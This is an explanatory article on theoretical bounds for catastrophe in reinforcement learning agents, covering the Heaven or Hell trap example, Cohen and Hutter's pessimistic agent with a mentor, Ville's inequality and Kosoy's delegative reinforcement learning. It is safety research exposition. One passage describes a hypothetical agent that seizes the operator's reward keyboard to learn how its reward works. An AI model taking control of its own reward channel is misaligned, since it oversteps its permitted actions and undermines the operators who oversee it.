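# Bounding catastrophe in learning agents: prior mass on the truth versus smoothness of risk

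## Why must an agent that can make irreversible mistakes assume something?

A learning agent acts, observes what follows, and uses those observations to act better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to maximize the total. Most of the theory concerns learning by trial and error, which works as long as the agent can recover from its errors. Here, a *catastrophe* is harm that no later good performance can make up for, as when a surgical robot kills a patient. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost.

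Researchers have proved bounds on how much harm of this kind a learning agent will do, and each proof needs an assumption. The two main assumptions in the literature are that the agent's initial beliefs give the truth some probability and that risk changes only gradually between similar situations. A small example shows why some assumption is necessary.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, a and b. As long as the agent takes a, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to a second state where the reward is always 0. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

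Before the first step the two environments look the same, so the agent must choose in the same way in both. Suppose it runs for T steps and picks action a first with probability p. In the first environment it falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p, so it loses about (1 − p)T in expected reward. In the second it loses about pT. These losses add up to about T, so at least one of them is about T/2 or more, and the agent minimizes the larger loss by setting p = 1/2.

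Osband and Van Roy (2016) give the same figure in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* for the case where each environment is equally likely. No algorithm can get its expected *regret* below T/2, where regret is how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, here the best one. This holds even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is good. More computing power would not help either, because only the result of the first action distinguishes the two environments, and half the time that result is the trap.

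Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives an early version of the example. The agent's first output sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and Hutter concludes that no single system can do well both in this environment and in one with the outcomes swapped. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, the agent can pray or curse, and a single curse causes maximum loss from then on. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the example to show that fully general environments are not learnable, in the sense that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

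### Why ordinary learning guarantees do not help

Learning theory has many algorithms with proven performance, but an agent that can make irreversible mistakes can't simply use one of them, partly because of what the proofs bound. The usual goal is *sublinear regret*, which means that total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

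Suppose an agent's total errors grow with the square root of time. If it makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps, it will make 10,000 in its first hundred million, so its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. By the usual standard, this agent is learning very well. But the falling rate doesn't help if even one of the first 1,000 errors is fatal.

A safety guarantee needs *subconstant regret*, which means that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the time horizon grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) target this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and change the scoring to match. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's score is the product of these payoffs, which by the chain rule of probability equals its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run.

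The choice between a sum and a product matters a great deal. Suppose the agent makes its 1,000 errors in a million steps, each error carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and every other step is perfectly safe. The sum of the payoffs is 999,990 out of a possible 1,000,000. The product is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. An agent with a nearly perfect total has roughly one chance in 23,000 of surviving. (The sum is not useless, though. The overall chance of catastrophe is never more than the sum of the risks at each step, so driving that whole sum to zero would be enough.)

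The other part of the trouble is that the standard proofs assume Heaven or Hell away. The assumption comes in several forms, some of them easy to miss:

- *Resets.* The agent's life consists of episodes, and after each one it goes back to the start.
- *Connectedness.* From any state, some policy leads to any other state, so there are no traps.
- *Bounded losses.* In simple problems where actions do not change the state, a floor under the reward means that one bad choice can only cost so much.

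In Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), an agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Liaw and Plaut show that if inputs range so widely that their average distance from familiar inputs is infinite, there are reward functions for which any algorithm that always acts on the first step has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Standard algorithms for these problems begin by trying every action at least once.

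Changing what counts as success can also give a positive result. Hutter considered counting the fatal choice in heaven and hell as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Later work on *asymptotic optimality* similarly requires the agent to eventually do as well as anyone could from its current situation. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that Thompson sampling meets a version of this standard. They also warn readers to treat the standard with caution, because all actions inside a trap are equally bad and a trapped agent therefore counts as optimal. To get sublinear regret as well, they have to add a recoverability assumption. Roughly, it says that an agent that has followed the worst possible policy for a long time can still switch to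 the best one and regain almost everything.

Asymptotically optimal agents tend to enter traps rather than avoid them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that must become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, and assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Suppose such an agent has tried some course of action only a finite number of times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. The agent cannot rule that environment out, so it has to try again, and it ends up trying everything infinitely often. If some course of action has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With probability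 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to reach its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing many others too.

### Three ways out, and why asking for help is not enough

Plaut and colleagues (2025) sort the literature by how each paper avoids the Heaven or Hell problem. Most papers assume that all errors are recoverable, which doesn't help when some are not. A smaller group gives the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact list of forbidden actions or a starting policy that is certain to be safe. Kosoy does not consider prior knowledge a strong assumption in itself, because people already have it for any task they can do. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the algorithm, which requires either writing it down formally or putting a human in the loop.

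The third approach is to let the agent ask for help. A *mentor* is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action, and a *query* is one such request. (Some papers say "advisor" or "demonstrator".) Where no mentor is available, a safe option to do nothing can partly substitute for one, as in the model of Liaw and Plaut. They also prove that if every input is far from familiar ones, the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would be beneficial, and it cannot achieve sublinear regret.

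In the two-environment example, one query to a mentor who knows the right action is enough. The agent asks, the mentor takes a, and the agent takes a from then on. This works because the agent faces the same choice at every step, whereas a real agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. It could query every time, but then the mentor would be doing the job and the agent would have learned nothing. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore also require the number of queries to be sublinear, so that the rate of asking falls to zero. The agent then acts alone at nearly every step, often in a situation where it has never seen the mentor act.

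So the agent must know when to ask, which means judging an untried action in a new situation from what it saw in other situations. The mentor's answers do not contain a rule for doing this. Plaut and colleagues (2024) study an agent without such a rule, whose payoff is 1 when it matches the mentor and 0 when it does not, so every mistake is fatal. They prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary learning to succeed.

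### Two ways to judge an untried action

One candidate is a list of possible worlds. Each entry is a *world model*, a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. As data come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probabilities it gives them afterwards. If w(ν) is the prior probability of world ν, and ν(h) is the probability of the history h in that world, then

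w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ρ) · ρ(h),

where the sum runs over all worlds ρ on the list.

In the two-environment example, suppose the agent gives each environment a prior of 1/2 and assumes that the mentor never enters traps. The agent queries the mentor once, and the mentor takes a. The mentor would do that with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the posterior of the first environment is 1. The agent can now rule out b without trying it. When several environments remain plausible, the agent can be pessimistic and choose the action whose worst case across them is best.

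All this depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose that in the real world *a* is safe on odd days and *b* on even days, but the agent doesn't consider this world. On day one the mentor takes *a*. The agent becomes certain that *a* is always safe, takes it without the mentor on day two, and falls into the trap. Because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior, a world that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent sees.

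How much prior probability an agent gives the truth also matters. In experiments with a safe and a risky family of worlds, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior at first treated the world as mostly safe. They kept choosing the high-reward option that held the trap, and had high catastrophe rates. An agent that did not assign a single probability to "risky" avoided this, but its caution led to much higher regret when the world was fairly safe. Designs that start from a weighted list of worlds often include a mentor that can take over. For example, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects drops to a set threshold.

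The other candidate needs no list of worlds. It needs a measure of distance between situations, plus the assumption that risk changes slowly with distance. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest amount by which the function can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose a mentor lands a delivery drone in a 10 km/h wind, using a procedure with a 0.1% risk of a crash. If L is 0.01 percentage points per km/h, the same procedure has a risk of at most 0.12% in a 12 km/h wind and at most 0.6% in a 60 km/h wind. An agent with a tolerance of 0.2% can land alone in winds of up to 20 km/h and should ask for help above that.

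Plaut and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the loss from reusing the mentor's action from a similar situation, a condition they call local generalization. Other work bounds a kernel norm, a different measure of how rough a function is. But smoothness alone is not enough. The 2024 paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that makes a sublinear number of queries is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even when local generalization holds.

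The world that alternates between odd and even days is also a problem for this second candidate. If neighbouring days are one unit apart, the safety of action a drops from 1 to 0 over a single unit, so L must be at least 1. With an L that large, the bound doesn't rule out any level of risk on the next day, so a careful agent asks for help every day. With a smaller L, the agent takes a on day two and falls into the trap, just as the Bayesian agent did. Both agents can be repaired, but someone has to give the Bayesian agent a longer list of worlds and the second agent a measure of distance that puts odd days far from even ones.

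## How does a pessimistic Bayesian agent bound catastrophe?

An agent with a list of possible worlds can avoid a fatal action it has never tried if it gives enough weight to a world on the list where that action is fatal. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built a complete agent on this idea. They proved that it will probably never be the first to bring about an event of a certain kind, even if its designers can't define the event. The proof uses a general property of Bayes' rule, which is that if the truth starts with some prior probability, its posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below that prior.

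### How the agent chooses

The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with a countable set of world models, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. Every model has a prior above zero, and one of them matches the real world, μ. Cohen and Hutter assume little else about μ. What happens next may depend on the entire history, situations need not recur, and there may be traps.

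A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the history. Its *value* in a world is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over the world models.
2. It goes down the list from the most probable model until the models it has taken cover more than a fixed fraction β of the posterior.
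3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value the policy has in any of these top models.
4. It follows the policy whose lowest value is highest, unless it decides to ask the mentor.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant, has four world models left, and can follow the usual procedure or take a shortcut.

| World model | Posterior | Value of usual procedure | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
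| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes expected value takes the shortcut, because its average value is 0.81, compared with 0.59 for the usual procedure. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent also takes the shortcut, because models A and B already cover 90% of the posterior and the shortcut's worst value in them is 0.8. With β = 0.95, the agent must also consider model C, in which the shortcut destroys the plant, so it follows the usual procedure.

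Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example in which an operator in Oxford types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world model, the reward measures how satisfied the operator is, and in another it is whatever number someone types. Both fit the data. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, since it could gain a great deal. If the pessimistic agent has both models in its top set, it assigns this plan a value no higher than the plan has under the first model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this settles the matter.

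### When it asks the mentor

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs another way to discover good strategies. It keeps a second countable list, which contains mentor models. Each mentor model is a policy the mentor might be following, and the agent updates the models' probabilities only on steps where the mentor acts.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and computes the value X of following that mentor in that world. It also computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. The agent asks if X > Y + Z, where Z is a fresh random number above zero. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2 and X exceeds Y by 0.3, the agent asks with probability 15%. Because Z is random, the agent may ask whenever X exceeds Y, but it may also act alone however good the mentor looks.

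The agent also asks whenever Y = 0, which means that every policy it could follow has a value of zero in at least one top model. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*. They require the real rewards to stay above some small positive number so that the agent doesn't keep asking for this reason forever. The agent therefore never receives a reward of zero, though it considers one possible.

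### Why the truth stays plausible

In step 2 the agent discards the least probable models, so it would be in danger if an unlucky run of observations put the true model among them. Suppose a pump starts half the time, the only rival to the true model gives it an 80% chance of starting, and each model has a prior of 1/2. If the pump starts, the true model's posterior drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. If it fails to start, the posterior rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71.

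Dividing 1 by each of these posteriors gives 2.6 and 1.4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 2, which is exactly 1 divided by the prior.

This is true in general. Write ξ(h) for the probability of history h averaged over all the world models, weighted by their priors. By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the posterior on the truth is

W(h) = 1 / w(μ | h) = ξ(h) / (w(μ) · μ(h)).

The next observation x arrives with its true probability, μ(x | h). To get the expected value of the next W, multiply each possible value by that probability and add up:

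Σ μ(x | h) · ξ(hx) / (w(μ) · μ(h) · μ(x | h)) = Σ ξ(hx) / (w(μ) · μ(h)) ≤ ξ(h) / (w(μ) · μ(h)) = W(h).

The factor μ(x | h) cancels, leaving a sum of ξ(hx) over the observations that can really occur. This sum is at most ξ(h), because the average model's probabilities for the next observation add up to 1. A policy gives an action the same probability whichever world is real, so that factor cancels too, and the bound holds however the agent picks its actions.

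A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. If the expected next value is equal or lower, it is a *supermartingale*. Cohen and Hutter describe W as a martingale. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove the slightly weaker supermartingale property. This is enough for the bound, and it also holds when a false model gives some probability to an observation that can't occur in reality.

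The last ingredient is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Ville in 1939. If a supermartingale never goes below zero and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Here W₀ is 1/w(μ). Setting λ to 1/(δ · w(μ)) gives

P( w(μ | h) ever falls to δ · w(μ) or below ) ≤ δ.

Bengio and colleagues explain this in terms of a stock price. W is the price of a share, which an investor buys at W₀ and sells if the price ever reaches W₀/δ. If that happens with probability q, the investor gets back at least q · W₀/δ on average, because the price is never negative. But the price never rises in expectation, so no rule about when to sell can make an expected profit. This means q · W₀/δ is at most W₀, so q is at most δ.

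If the truth has a prior of one in a million, for example, there is at most a 1% chance that its posterior will ever fall to one in a hundred million during the agent's lifetime.

Statisticians use the same fact. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of prior to posterior at the true value to produce estimates that stay valid however long sampling continues. Later safety work also uses this fact to protect an agent that imitates a person and to filter another agent's actions.

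The bound is nearly tight. Bengio and colleagues show this with two models that differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation. Suppose the truth has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while the rival gives it 100%. In 5% of cases the observation occurs, and the posterior of the truth falls to about 0.0505%, just above the limit of 0.05%. The two models make identical predictions from then on, so the posterior stays there. The inequality limits how far the posterior of the truth can fall, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent ever identifies the truth.

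### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that end in an action. In the chemical plant, E might be "the agent opens the vent while the reactor is above 400 degrees". Suppose this would cause an explosion, but nobody has ever done it or thought to forbid it.

The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical to the real world until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. If μ_E is in the agent's top set whenever E is possible, the agent won't cause E.

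- *The data can't separate μ_E from the truth.* As long as E has not happened, the two worlds give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both by the same factors, and the ratio of their posteriors stays where it began, at c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).
- *So μ_E stays plausible.* With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of μ stays above δ · w(μ) forever. Until E happens, the posterior of μ_E stays above c_E times that, which is δ · w(μ_E).
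- *A plausible enough model is always in the top set.* The models the agent leaves out have a combined posterior below 1 − β. If 1 − β is no larger than δ · w(μ_E), then μ_E can't be one of them.
- *The agent then avoids E or asks.* Any policy whose next action causes E has a value of zero in μ_E, so its worst case is zero. If some other policy has a worst case above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action.

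Cohen and Hutter call the result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor selects, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Since c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), the product c_E · w(μ) is w(μ_E), the prior on the imaginary world. The bound is therefore 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E). The safety of the plant depends on how much prior probability the agent gave to a world that works exactly like the real one except that opening the hot vent ruins everything.

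This world has to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within set limits on time and memory, such as polynomial time. A program for μ_E runs the program for μ and also checks at each step whether E has happened, so the check must use little enough time and memory to keep the combined program within the limits. The designers need to know roughly how hard E is to recognize, but they don't need to define E.

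They also don't need a separate guarantee for each disaster, because the only random part of the proof is whether the posterior of μ stays high. If it does, the proof covers at once every event whose imaginary world had a large enough prior, so there are no failure probabilities to add up.

The event can also be a step towards the harm, such as "taking an action that makes an explosion likely within a year". This event happens when the agent acts, even if the explosion comes much later. But such events are harder to check, and they will have a smaller w(μ_E) under a prior that favours simple worlds.

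Let E be "taking an action that the mentor would never take in this situation". The mentor can't cause this event, and the agent probably won't be the first to. So if checking for E takes little enough computation, the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The mentor only has to avoid causing a disaster and doesn't have to recognize danger, which may be hard if a disaster needs a complicated sequence of actions.

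### What the bound demands in numbers

Suppose the real world has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and c_E is 10⁻³, so the prior on μ_E is 10⁻⁹. To keep the probability of failure at or below 1%, the designers need

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹.

The agent has to consider enough world models to cover all but one part in a hundred billion of its posterior. At β = 0.99, (1 − β)/w(μ_E) is ten million, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is about minus ten million. The bound is informative only when 1 − β is smaller than w(μ_E).

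These priors are generous because, in a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, they correspond to describing the whole world in about 20 bits and the event in 10 more. Cohen and Hutter reply that an initial period of mentor-led actions could raise the probability of the truth before the agent acts alone.

Where the agent has relevant data, it can rule out false models quickly even with a threshold of 10⁻¹¹. If a false model starts with the same weight as the truth, and each observation is half as likely under it as under the truth, 37 observations push it below the threshold. But no amount of data will rule out false models that differ from the truth only about actions nobody has taken, and these are the models that make the agent both safe and timid.

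The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. Opening the vent at 400 degrees and switching on a better cooling system are both unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids both. Cohen and Hutter prove as a corollary that, with the same probability as in the theorem, causing an unprecedented event of the right complexity is never useful to the agent.

The mentor can set a precedent. Once the mentor switches on the cooling system and a positive reward follows, the posterior on the imaginary world where this leads to zero reward forever drops to zero. At a very high β, one demonstration may not be enough, because "switching it on for the second time" is also unprecedented. In the same way, if the mentor causes a harmful event once and the rewards stay positive, that precedent removes the protection against it.

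It is unclear how much the agent could still achieve. Cohen and Hutter suggest as a rule of thumb that an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real. They expect such an agent to outperform people, who often miss such patterns. But in the example, the safety bound guarantees nothing at β = 0.99. At the β where the bound limits the risk to 1%, the agent could, by the same rule of thumb, exploit only patterns with less than a one in a hundred billion chance of being coincidence.

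### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that with probability 1, in the long run, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept outperforming the agent's by some fixed margin. By the martingale result, the true world and the true mentor policy keep some minimum posterior probability, so the agent would keep drawing this pair and asking the mentor. At times it would ask for k steps in a row. Over time, each world model either loses all its probability or comes to predict correctly what follows from the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent would learn where the mentor's actions lead over those k steps. Its own policy would then match any gain available within them, and the mentor's remaining advantage would have to come more than k steps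 later. Because the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, an advantage that far away is worth at most γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. This contradicts the fixed margin.

These results give no rates, so the theorem would hold whether the agent took a thousand steps to match its mentor or a billion. They also don't cap the number of queries. If the probability of asking fell as 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps, but it would never stop for good. Such bounds are hard to get partly because the world models are so varied. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* notes that with a prior over all computable worlds, an agent's confidence that its rewards will stay acceptable forever can grow more slowly than any computable function.

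The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's own history. If the agent wrecks the plant, the mentor could do no better from there, so the agent counts as having matched the mentor, just as a trapped agent counts as asymptotically optimal. The performance result therefore gives no protection against traps, and all the safety comes from the theorem about precedent. A stronger benchmark would be worse, since Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent guaranteed to become optimal has to try everything.

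*Golden Handcuffs* describes a later agent that improves on some of this. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss of −L, so ordinary expected value makes it wary of anything new without a worst case over models. The agent can have several mentors, and the number of steps on which it is noticeably worse than the best of them grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Ignoring constants, that is around 10,000 steps in the first million. Its safety bound also doesn't depend on the complexity of the real world, which enters Cohen and Hutter's bound through w(μ). But the comparison with its mentors still starts from the agent's own history.

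### The coin-flip mentor

The agent does not necessarily become a copy of its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter give a simple counterexample with two actions, heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks heads more than half the time.

This helps performance but exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. By Ville's inequality, E would have probability at most about 1% if the mentor made every choice, but it has probability 1 under the pessimistic agent.

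The theorem about precedent still holds, because it only concerns who takes the last step. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't tip the observer over the line. But it can bring the count of heads close to the line, and then the mentor, still flipping a fair coin, crosses it. So the mentor has to avoid causing a disaster in the situations the agent creates, not only when working alone.

### From the ideal agent to a real one

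Nobody could run this agent with a rich set of world models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm approximates the posterior, which involves an infinite sum, and then plans by checking every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ futures to check.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a trainable version. An adversary learns a world model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the agent's data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. The worse the fit the designers allow, the more pessimistic the agent becomes. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act at all, which the post describes as a graceful failure.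 The proposal has no theorem like the one about precedent.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what can go wrong when a trained predictor replaces the ideal Bayesian average. Training keeps the average error small, but the error can be concentrated in worlds with a low prior. In a world with prior w, the error can be up to about 1/w times the average, or a billion times for a prior of 10⁻⁹. It can be larger still if the agent behaves differently from the policy that produced the training data.

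Training also puts no constraint on predictions about actions that never occur in the data. The proof about precedent depends on such a prediction, that rewards might be zero after an event E that has never happened. The ideal agent gets this prediction from its prior, but a trained predictor could fit its data perfectly and still expect high rewards after E. Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which handing over to the mentor at the same moments as the ideal agent does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids E.

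## How does delegative reinforcement learning avoid traps?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can work in almost any environment, but the results about it give no rates, and an agent stuck in a trap still counts as having matched its mentor. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* avoids both problems by giving the agent a finite list of simple worlds. The agent is compared with the best possible policy from the first step, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts against it. The mentor can be mediocre, as long as it never does anything irreversible.

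### The setting

The environment is a *Markov decision process*, which means the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has finitely many states and actions. The agent knows each state's reward, which is between 0 and 1, but doesn't know where its actions lead or how the mentor behaves.

The agent has N hypotheses, each a joint guess about these two things. One hypothesis is true, and each has a prior probability of 1/N. At every step the agent either acts or *delegates*, which means it lets the mentor choose and take the action. After delegating, the agent sees what the mentor did and which state followed.

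With a discount factor of γ per step, the agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 0.01 means the agent loses 1% of the total it would collect if every reward were 1.

Under every hypothesis, the mentor has to be *ε-sane*, which means that two things hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that gives up long-run value, meaning the value that remains achievable as γ approaches 1.
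- With probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for any sufficiently patient agent.

A sane mentor can waste a thousand steps, because a temporary loss stops mattering as γ approaches 1. In a world without traps, even a mentor who acts at random is sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do no better than chance, so the agent has to learn to outperform the mentor.

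The first condition is strict. Suppose a spacecraft has two docking procedures, one that destroys it 0.1% of the time and one that destroys it 0.11% of the time. If nothing safer is available, a sane mentor can use the first procedure but can never use the second.

### The algorithm

The agent uses posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, and adds a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
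2. At each step, it looks up the optimal action under that hypothesis.
3. If the mentor might take this action under every surviving hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, using the new state and the mentor's action if there was one.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

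Suppose the spacecraft can coast, make a short burn or make a long burn, and the agent has three hypotheses left. The middle columns give the probability that the mentor takes each action.

| Hypothesis | Belief | Coast | Short burn | Long burn | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Short burn |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Long burn |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Short burn |

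If the agent draws A or C, it makes the short burn by itself, because the mentor might do so under all three hypotheses. If it draws B, it would choose the long burn, but the mentor would never do that under A or C, so the agent delegates. If the mentor then makes the long burn, only B survives. If the mentor coasts, the agent learns little, and its belief in B falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

A sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. As long as the true hypothesis survives, everything the agent does alone is safe too. The agent therefore never has to work out whether the long burn is dangerous.

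This is why "never" has to mean a probability of exactly zero. If the real mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the self-destruct button by accident, and every surviving hypothesis allowed for this, self-destruction would pass the check in step 3. The theorem rules this case out by assumption.

Step 5 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter's threshold β has a similar function. In both designs, the danger is that the agent stops considering the true hypothesis.

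### What the agent loses, and why

Kosoy's theorem bounds the regret averaged over which of the N hypotheses is true. Write |A| for the number of actions and m for the cost of a recoverable mistake, measured roughly in steps' worth of reward and averaged over the hypotheses. For some constant C, the average regret is at most

C · [ ηN + m/T + √((1 − γ) T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|) ].

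| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may drop the true hypothesis, and then nothing protects it from traps. |
| m/T | Each interval may leave the agent in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached. |
| √((1 − γ) T ln N / η) | The agent may spend an interval following the best policy for a false hypothesis. |
| ((1 − γ) T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + \|A\|) | The agent delegates, and the mentor may act badly. |

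The factor ln N is the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy. Both terms that contain it rest on the idea that the agent learns something whenever it risks losing reward. If the hypothesis it drew predicts more reward than a typical alternative does, the rewards it receives are evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Delegation works in a similar way. When the agent delegates because an action failed the check, at least one surviving hypothesis has the mentor taking that action with probability above ε, and at least one has the mentor never taking it. Each has a probability of at least η. Watching the mentor therefore removes, on average, an amount of uncertainty proportional to ηε. Since the agent starts with only ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most

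ln N / ( η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)) ),

provided it doesn't drop the truth. With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this comes to about 121,000 delegations, however long the agent runs. The chance of dropping the truth is up to 9.9%. Lowering η to 0.0001 cuts that chance to about 1%, but raises the limit to 1.2 million delegations.

### The chance of dropping the truth

Kosoy's proof separates the risk of traps from the other losses by comparing the agent with an imaginary one. Whenever the imaginary agent is about to drop the true hypothesis, it receives a signal that reveals the truth. It therefore never takes an action that gives up long-run value. The real agent behaves the same way unless it drops the true hypothesis, so the term ηN contains its entire risk of choosing a trap.

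The figure comes from a counting argument. If each of the N hypotheses is equally likely to be true, the agent's beliefs are accurate probabilities, so a hypothesis with a probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time. The agent can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses, so the chance that it drops the true one is at most (N − 1)η.

The martingale bound used for the pessimistic agent gives almost the same number. The true hypothesis starts with probability 1/N, so the chance that its posterior ever falls to η is at most ηN. Dropping other hypotheses can only raise its probability, so the bound still applies. The bound also holds whichever hypothesis is true, whereas the counting argument holds only on average. In both arguments, the risk depends on how far the threshold lies below the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

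### Choosing η and T

A lower η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it increases delegation and slows learning. Longer intervals reduce the losses from switching between policies, but the agent then follows each false hypothesis for longer. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so all four terms shrink at the same rate, (1 − γ)^(1/4).

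If we ignore every other factor, an agent that plans 100 million steps ahead has a regret of about 1%, or a million steps' worth of reward, and delegates about 100 times.

The other factors are large, however. The theorem bounds the average regret over N hypotheses, and all of the regret could fall on one of them, so the worst-case bound is N times larger. With the best choice of η, the average bound grows as N^(1/2) and the worst-case bound as N^(3/2).

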